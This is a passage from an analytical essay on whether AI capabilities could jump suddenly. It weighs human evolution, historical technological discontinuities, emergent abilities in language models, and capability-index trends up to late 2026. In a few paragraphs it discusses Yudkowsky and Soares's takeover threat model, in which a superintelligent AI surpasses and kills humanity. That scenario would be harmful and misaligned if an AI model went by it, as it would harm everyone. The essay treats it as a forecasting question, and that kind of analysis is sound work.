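Shah is right about what Christiano's argument claims, but one of Ngo's objections still applies. Developers often cannot train directly for usefulness, so they train for something easy to measure, such as predicting the next word of a text, and hope that broader abilities come with it. An ability that nobody measures could then change as abruptly as the colour of the horses. Between training runs, however, developers and customers try the systems on real work and put money into the better ones. Such a jump might surprise them once, but they seem unlikely to leave a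 valuable ability undeveloped for as long as evolution did.

### The cultural account

Many psychologists think that humans owe their power mainly to learning from one another, rather than to the leap in individual intelligence described so far. They think this learning lets each generation start with what earlier ones found out.

The timing favours this account. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years but has farmed for only about the last 10,000. Before that, people with brains about as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering, with far less power over the world than their descendants have. Neanderthals had brains similar in size to ours but died out about 40,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from an Indonesian island, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's.

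Experiments also support this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learnt to read or count at school. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under moving cups or picking the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger or copying a demonstrated solution to a problem. On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time and orang-utans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent and both kinds of ape about half that.

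In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups build on what they have already learned. They gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and released a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another, copied one another and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

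These results have limits. The testers were human, which may have helped the children on social tasks. Two-year-olds also have many years of mental growth ahead of them, so the fact that they only matched chimpanzees on physical tasks does not show that adult humans would do no better. Access to culture is also not enough to produce human abilities, since none of the chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes learnt to hold a conversation or do algebra. Humans must have some special ability to absorb what others know, even if they use it less for inventing things themselves.

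That ability could also have a threshold. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully animals copy. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten learners on average before it disappears, and at 95 per cent it passes through twenty. No level of accuracy stands out here, as with errors in a long task, but one can if people build new skills out of old ones.

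If each generation keeps 94 per cent of the skills it inherits and invents new ones equal to 5 per cent of them, the stock of skills shrinks by 1 per cent a generation. After 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, less than a hundredth of it is left. If copying improves to 96 per cent, the stock grows by 1 per cent a generation and ends up about 145 times larger. The ability to copy can therefore have a natural threshold, with the same arithmetic as a chain reaction.

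But nothing dramatic happens when a species crosses the threshold. At 1 per cent a generation, the stock of culture takes about 70 generations to double. This slow growth bears on an exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano argued that a new process of improvement overtakes an old one when the two are about equally fast, not after the new one has become vastly faster, and he gave culture overtaking genetic evolution as an example. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory the two had ever been equally fast. Stone handaxes suggest an answer, since their makers changed the design very little for more than a million years. For most of that time, culture seems to have changed about as slowly as genes.

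### Why language models may not repeat the leap

If culture explains the human leap, AI has a different starting point. An early human with a slightly better gift for learning from others had little to learn, because nobody had yet accumulated much knowledge. There was therefore little evolutionary pressure to become better at learning. Once knowledge and the ability to learn it began to grow, each drove the other. Developers, by contrast, train a language model from the beginning on a large part of what people have written down, so every small gain in its ability to use that material is useful immediately. The amount of human knowledge also stays nearly fixed while the model improves, at least until AI itself adds much to it.

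Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly improve much faster, as humanity's did. Pope points out that before culture, each generation of animals went through many billions of steps of learning and lost all of it when they died, leaving only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Speech and teaching let humans keep some of that learning, which was a very large gain to make at once. AI training has no comparable loss, because the network keeps what it learns and its owners can copy it exactly.

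This is the best reason to think that the human leap will not recur in the same form, but it applies more strongly to training than to use. Present models are poor at learning after training, so most of what a model works out in one conversation is lost when the conversation ends, much as a chimpanzee's discoveries die with it. Less is lost than among chimpanzees, because developers can already train new models on records of older models' work. If developers found a way for millions of copies to pool what they learn on the job, AI would gain something like culture a second time, with perfect copying. Estimating how far AI's own discoveries could feed further progress requires evidence about AI research rather than human evolution.

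### What Yudkowsky and Soares now claim

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restate the argument from apes in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "Probably". They take the human case as evidence of at least one threshold in intelligence, but acknowledge how little can be learned from it. The threshold might have involved communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of many abilities that all had to be good enough, or something no one has thought of. They therefore do not claim to know how far today's AI is from such a threshold. The next leap might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research.

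The first of these possibilities has already been tested several times. By the cited figures, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learnt, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, equivalent to between five and six successive 3.5-fold increases. The models became much more capable, but none of these steps produced a jump like the one from apes to humans. Parameters are not neurons, and the next increase might be different. Still, the enormous effect of one threefold or fourfold increase in human evolution is no longer much of a reason to expect the same from the next one in AI.

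Yudkowsky and Soares also accept part of the cultural reply. Language and science may have been thresholds for humans but not for AI, because AI has had some knowledge of both from the start. They instead offer a version of the missing-part argument, in which something could "click" once developers give AI better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. This forecast is hard to test, because any amount of smooth progress so far is compatible with a threshold whose kind and position are unknown.

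Their case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because a threshold would shorten the warning. A government that waits until AI is slightly better than people at everything may have very little time left. Evidence against a threshold would therefore weaken their argument for acting quickly, but not their argument about the final outcome.

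### What one case can support

The rise of humans shows that power need not grow in step with brain size, and that a lineage can go from marginal to dominant without a radically new kind of brain. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate what share of lineages would make such a leap after tripling their brain size, and starts by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. One observed leap raises the average estimate from a half to two thirds, but the range that contains the true share with 90 per cent probability still runs from 22 to 97 per cent.

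The human case is not a random sample, because only a species that has made the leap can wonder about it. Even if only one lineage in a million made it, its members would still find a leap in their own past. The cases without a leap deserve as much attention. Large brains evolved independently in several groups of mammals, and *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds shifts towards larger brains for a given body size in the human line and also in lemurs and capuchin monkeys, which never built a civilisation.

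Human evolution also provides no evidence about what lies above human intelligence, including whether there is a second threshold, because no animal has gone further.

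## How often past technologies jumped

Human evolution provides only one example of a leap, but researchers can measure many trends in the history of technology. A sudden rise in the power of AI would need no special explanation if such trends often jump, but if they rarely do, anyone who expects one needs a reason to think that intelligence differs from technologies such as ships and explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020) is the main attempt to count these jumps.

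### How the researchers measured a jump

Researchers at AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they asked on Facebook and Quora, searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs, and advertised a bounty, which Discover magazine put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each promising case, they looked for a natural measure with usable records. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could have used the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injured workers. The choice often depended on which figures had survived. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

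For each new record, they estimated how fast the metric had been growing until then. They usually assumed either a straight line or steady percentage growth, whichever seemed to fit, and took the average rate since the current trend began. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and the last record, set five years ago, was 600. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a day does not count as a jump.

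A researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and called those that did *robust*. When the earlier records are few or erratic, a trend line drawn through them is unreliable, so a new point far from the line is not very surprising.

### Jumps in 38 trends

The final results list 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, of which 39 exceeded a hundred years. Of the 88, 20 were robust, and 14 were both robust and larger than a hundred years. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, and came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

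*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the ten jumps. The earliest is the Pyramid of Djoser, which reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, up from a previous record of around 13 metres. The others are the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the gun Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

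Several of these jumps were in something of little use by itself. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any text longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts therefore separated *features*, such as a ship's size, which are desirable but not the purpose of the work, from measures of *performance*, which come close to the purpose.

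| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Of these, over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as the energy of particle accelerators | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, and trends in performance had 0.3. Six trends are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the difference is consistent with people searching hardest for improvements where they care most, and finding many small ones. The usefulness of an AI system is more like performance than like a feature.

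Grace also noticed that the pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate.

In 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and called the base rate "extremely low". Grace later concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

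### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT per kilogram to about twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of extending the old trend still give more than three thousand years.

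The cause lies mostly in physics. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that uranium can release about 80 million megajoules per kilogram, against 4.6 for TNT. The richest chemical fuel on her list, hydrogen, releases 142, while the poorest nuclear one, tritium, releases about 584,000. She adds that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could have started with a weak nuclear bomb and improved it. A reader objected that weak ones are possible, such as the later Davy Crockett, which had the force of about ten tons of TNT. But that weapon was also very small, and its power per kilogram was still far beyond any chemical explosive. The gap between chemical and nuclear energy therefore explains more of the jump than the chain reaction does. This means the record of explosives is no evidence about how quickly a single pile goes from inert to reactive,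 which, as Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, is what the comparison between AI and the first nuclear pile in Chicago is about.

Early nuclear weapons show no such jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the whole wartime project over the first nine bombs. TNT cost around $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the price of TNT excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. The cost of delivery might also have fallen abruptly. Grace (2015) observes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that one nuclear weapon needs one aeroplane, while the same explosive power in small bombs needs many aeroplanes and crews.

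Records of penicillin's effect on syphilis show no jump, although many people remember one. American deaths from the disease fell steeply in the 1940s, but the largest departure from the earlier trend was equal to only five years of progress, according to AI Impacts. It came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 the United States still had only enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten patients. Doctors already had a treatment based on arsenic and bismuth, which cured over 90 per cent of patients who completed it. Perhaps only a quarter did, because it was toxic and took about a year of injections, whereas penicillin took about eight days. If penicillin caused a jump at all, it was in the total burden of treatment, for which AI Impacts found no good figures. That burden was already falling steeply, because the arsenic drugs had recently replaced mercury, which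 killed many patients.

### The next island

Some jumps happen because a steady improvement is worth little until it reaches a certain level. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, only slightly faster than the best liners, and could not have crossed a large lake. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next decade and a half, but this did not affect the record time for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane first flew the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. By then it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped by the equivalent of about 350 years of progress at the previous rate.

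Grace notes that such a jump can be predictable. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who saw the speed of rockets rising faster than that of aeroplanes could have foreseen a jump in the speed of intercontinental attack, even though rockets were improving steadily.

People who expect gradual progress reply that when a large gain is known to be possible, developers work towards it, and their effort uses up much of the gain. One example is the gun that becomes a hundred times more useful above 500 metres per second. Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $100 and costs $100 to make, while the fast gun is worth $10,000 and would cost $160,000 to make today. Metalworking is improving, so the cost halves every year. After four years it reaches $10,000 and manufacturers start making the fast gun. The speed of guns jumps that year,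 but a buyer still gets only a dollar's worth of gun for each dollar. He gets two dollars' worth a year later and four the year after that, so value for money starts to grow faster but never jumps.

The reply assumes that manufacturers know how valuable reaching the threshold would be. If nobody discovers until the eighth year that 500 metres per second makes such a difference, the cost will already have fallen to $625, and the first buyers will get sixteen dollars' worth for each dollar. High-temperature superconductors, the ceramics among Grace's ten events, came close to this. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, so they had little reason to fund a search. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The following year another worked at over 90 degrees, which amounted to 140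 years of progress.

AI Impacts cites the nuclear bomb in support of the reply, but the bomb fits it less well than it seems to. Physicists mostly came to believe in nuclear weapons from about 1939, by which time they were already worth building. Grace points out that nobody had turned them down earlier as too expensive and waited while costs slowly fell. The weapons should therefore have been cheap for their value. Grace guesses that the United States spent the difference on building them faster, for instance by enriching uranium in several ways at once, and other countries later built their bombs for much less. On this account effort did offset the gain, but only after the discovery, and because there was a war.

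For AI, the offsetting argument is strongest where developers can see what an advance would be worth. They know the value of a system that could do an accountant's whole job, and they will pay for partial and expensive versions first. But a natural threshold in intelligence might be invisible until somebody crosses it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that a straight line on a graph may well continue for another year or two without anyone knowing what height on it matters in the real world. Developers can't direct extra money at a threshold if they don't know where it is, so the offsetting argument gives little reason to rule out a jump there, though it also gives no reason to think such a threshold exists.

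### From ships and bombs to intelligence

The figure of 32 per cent is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to study jumps. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had a big discontinuity, and assumed that a third of these would survive a stricter investigation, which gives about one technology in ten. His judgements rest mostly on reading encyclopedia entries. Still, a member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had studied seven of the technologies he considered likely big jumps and had confirmed three. The same proportion of his 12 would be about five in 50, or again one in ten.

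Both investigations found that a single trend has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump each year, or about 2 per cent over twenty years. But AI has many trends that could matter, such as skill at programming, persuasion or designing weapons. If there were fifty of them and they moved independently, the chance of at least one large jump in twenty years would be 64 per cent. The true figure should be lower, because one improved model raises many skills together. Even so, the low rate for a single trend is not a good reason to expect no jumps in any of them.

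The number of jumps also depends on which curve researchers fit to the earlier trend. Across two measures of size, Royal Navy warships made 17 jumps relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one. Fitting a hyperbola also reduces the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. Critics say that with enough hindsight somebody can find a smooth metric for anything. One of them, in the discussion of the follow-up essay *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argued that people in the 1930s could have learned far more about the coming bomb from measurements of atomic masses than from any trend in explosives. He is right about the bomb, but intelligence has no equivalent measurements yet, so trends are among the few things a forecaster can use.

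Another critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. A technology can improve gradually for the people who build it and still shock everyone else when it reaches them. The method can also miss very rapid change. Jet and rocket cars raised the growth of the land speed record from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164, yet measured against a single straight line through all the records, there was no jump equal to even ten years of progress. A fast AI takeoff could similarly fail to register as a jump.

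The investigation also leaves out first steps from zero, because identifying a jump requires at least two earlier points. It counts the first flight across the Atlantic only because ships had already set a record for crossing it. AI Impacts answers that anything important would also show up in some older and broader measure. That is reasonable, but AI Impacts has the least data on broad measures. Only eight of the 38 trends measure something other than product features and performance or technical features, yet a natural threshold in intelligence would matter through its effect on something very broad, such as wealth or military power.

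Ships and explosives are also tools for particular jobs, whereas AI might replace the people who do them. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image-labelling errors, had no jump of ten years, but both measure narrow skills. Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to 30 per cent, admittedly without a principled method. He also said that figures like his might hold only while humans do the research, as they did for every technology on both lists.

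## Whether abilities appear suddenly in AI models

Very few of the trends that AI Impacts studied involve AI, but researchers can look for jumps in AI models directly. Developers train language models in many sizes and give them all the same tests. If ability has thresholds, some skills should be missing from every model below a certain size and present in the models above it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from earlier tests. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so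 until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance after seeing one example, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without a major design change.

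The same skill can appear at different sizes in different models. LaMDA needed five times as many parameters as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower the number needed.

### How scoring creates jumps

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is low when it gives the correct token a high probability. On six of the emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance.

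*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method produces most of the jumps. If a model's loss on each token is ℓ, it chooses the right token with probability e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability e^(−Lℓ). When every token must be right and L is large, a small fall in the loss can therefore greatly raise the score. Errors are not quite independent in practice, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

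This is the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of a hundred-step task. The table applies it to a task of 20 steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Correct steps, on average | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds less than one correct step on average, but it more than doubles the chance of completing the task.

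Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answers were four or five digits long, the share that were fully correct jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the improvement was smooth. They also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums did better than chance when tested on enough questions. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time will often get nothing right on a test of 50 questions.

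They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the jumps that people had identified by hand. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. In a more direct test on LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice questions, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

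This shows that a jump in a test score is weak evidence of a jump in ability. Some jumps may still have causes other than scoring, and four GPT-3 models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

### When only the whole task counts

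An all-or-nothing score is sometimes more useful than a smoother metric. If the correct sum is 7,912, the answers 7,913 and 1,912 each have one wrong digit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 6,000. An accountant can't use either. A program with one faulty line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. In such cases, the all-or-nothing score measures what users care about, so a steep rise in it is a real rise in usefulness.

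The accuracy at which usefulness rises sharply depends on the length of the task, however. Suppose an office has four jobs, of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and any mistake ruins a job. An AI that makes errors on 10 per cent of steps completes 31 per cent of the jobs on average. At 1 per cent it completes 57 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it completes 82 per cent. Each tenfold cut in errors adds about 25 points, even though success at each of the longer jobs rises steeply. Gains across an economy with tasks of many lengths would therefore be fairly steady, unless most of the valuable tasks were about equally long.

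Progress along a steep curve can also take years. If an AI starts with errors on 20 per cent of steps and halves that rate every year, its success on the 20-step task rises from 1 per cent to 12, 36, 60 and then 78 per cent over four years. People can also use the AI before it is reliable, if they can find and correct its mistakes quickly. If checking a piece of work takes as long as doing it, they gain little until the AI rarely makes mistakes.

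Real work may also need more reliability than tests suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. So even a sharp rise in test scores may affect the economy gradually.

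### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Some jumps persist when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models' loss in training with their results on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. Results improve markedly only once the loss falls below a certain value. This threshold remains when the researchers replace accuracy with the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

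The sudden gains on MMLU may come from models learning the multiple-choice format, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Until a model can answer in that format, its score barely reflects what else it has learnt.

In their own experiments, they tested the role of chance by training hundreds of small networks that differed only in their *random seed*, which determines a network's initial connection strengths and the order of its training examples. The networks learnt to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well mostly rose gradually with size.

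A gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a sudden jump. Suppose networks of four increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent chance of learning a skill. If a researcher trains one network of each size, the most likely result is that the two smaller networks fail and the two larger ones succeed. The researcher may then conclude that a network must be at least the third size to learn the skill, even though about one in ten of the smallest networks would learn it.

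The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, so the split is not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The same split appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers made 80 copies, replaced the last layers of each with different random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. Some copies almost never gave a valid answer, while others scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All 80 copies of a model three times larger scored around that level or better.

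There was also a real minimum size for adding longer numbers. Networks with one layer never learnt to do it, however wide they were, and the shallowest networks that succeeded had three. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar limit for transformers, the design behind most language models. No transformer can solve the paper's retrieval task without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. But that minimum depends on how difficult the task is, and there is no sign of a depth at which a network becomes capable in general.

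*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside copies of Pythia models saved during training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one task, a sequence ending in 9 began to repeat, and the model had to supply the final 9. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Copies were saved 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training. All the models of the two largest sizes learnt the task, but some smaller ones never did.

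The leap coincided with a change in the *attention heads*, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Two heads had weighted all earlier tokens roughly equally. One then began to pick out the previous token, and the other the token to copy. The model needed both, much as in the missing-part argument. When the researchers put the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the last copy of the model saved before the leap, that copy gained most of the performance it had lacked.

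This is good evidence that small models can learn a skill abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, measured in a network's internal state instead of its test scores. But like the speedup from merge sort, a sudden gain in one skill adds little to general ability.

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, is the closest known example of an abrupt change that improves many skills together. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which it appeared within a short window of training. Yet models with a few hundred million parameters already have simple forms of it, and these models have limited practical uses.

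Average scores can also hide changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses work in which scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions as models grow. The average stays level until one trend stops or reverses, and progress then seems to start suddenly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Experiments with hundreds of random seeds are too expensive for the largest models, so evidence about these models comes mostly from their test results over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines these results into one score for each model. It uses at least four test scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks.

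Combining benchmarks requires a way to compare an easy test with a hard one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method used for a similar index of mathematical ability. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). If a is 1, a model two units below the question's difficulty has a 12 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one two units above has an 88 per cent chance. A steady gain in ability thus produces an S-shaped rise in the chance of answering any single question correctly. Each model's ability is estimated by fitting these curves to results on many questions.

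Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the main index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The index can rise steadily without a steady rise in what AI can do in the world, because a point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of money, knowledge or power.

The index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024. Epoch AI first estimated a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Its later analysis, using data accessed on 1 September 2026, separates models with and without *reasoning*, meaning training to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the best models overall have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

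An increase in the index's growth from 6 points a year to 14 puts it 8 points above its old path after a year. Because the index gets there gradually, this is not a discontinuity. An overnight jump of 8 points would be one, equal to sixteen months of progress at the old rate. The faster growth matters more in the long run than a single jump, but it leaves intermediate systems that people can test and use along the way.

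Reasoning models brought a modest jump in ability, then faster progress. When the first one appeared, their trend line stood nearly 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The April 2026 report from Epoch AI likewise found a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast on three of the four measures it examined, including an index of mathematics tests and a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

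The three measures that accelerated largely test mathematics and programming. These fields suit reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts, because software can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check. Several other accelerating curves also fit the data well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a break on any particular date.

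### Readings from late 2026

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index. The previous record was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend that Epoch AI fitted in September gives about 168 for the release date, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new model's score was about 6 points above the trend, equal to five months of progress, and at the top of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the rise notable but warn that it is a single data point. By 19 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

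Other evidence suggests that progress may be speeding up again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined progress at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that abilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi thinks that Anthropic's public and unreleased models together show more than a single jump at Claude Mythos, though he says the public models alone could be read as showing that jump and no other change of pace.

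The estimate concerns one company and rests partly on judgement. Globaia notes that the estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the index, and that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate supports the view that progress has sped up further, but outsiders can't check by how much.

Readings at the top of the scale also depend on statistical choices. In the formula for the mathematics index, a perfect score implies infinite ability, so an analyst has to count it as slightly less than perfect. If all the questions on a test have the same difficulty and a is 1, counting a perfect score as 99 per cent puts the model 4.6 units above that difficulty, while counting it as 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new version of the main index that justifies its estimates of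 uncertainty better. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises this problem for the new version. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but a few points are enough to decide whether a new model is above the trend.

Zvi's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Perplexity is a version of the loss, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. It avoids the jumps that pass marks create. But the loss improved steadily even while Wei and colleagues' emergent abilities were still missing, so a smooth perplexity curve might give no warning that a particular ability was about to appear.

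### Whether any jump lies at the human level

Nearly all the jumps found so far lie well below the human level. The emergent abilities of 2022 appear where models first do better than chance, and a model scoring just above chance on MMLU is far below an expert in any of its subjects. Pythia's abrupt gains came in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, which most people find trivial. The long additions are harder for people, but the networks' success depended on the number of layers and on luck, which are unrelated to how well people add.

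The faster progress of reasoning models is a more plausible candidate, because it affected a broad set of abilities in systems that could already do much skilled work. But it followed a change in training method, and some evidence suggests that the models' level of ability was not the cause. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data, scored 136.6. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored 137.6 five months later, within the range expected from the slower trend. If passing about 137 points had been enough to speed up progress, models without reasoning should have improved faster from GPT-4.5 onward. The comparison is limited, because the series of models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5. Reasoning models have gone from 137 points to 174 with no further jump of more than a few months' progress.

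## How wide the human range is and how fast AI crosses it

The human level is a single threshold only if people are close in ability. The *human range* on a task is the span of ability from beginners, or the least able people, to the best. Steady progress takes AI past nearly everyone at about the same time if the range is narrow, but leaves it ahead of some people and behind others for years if the range is wide.

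### The village idiot and Einstein

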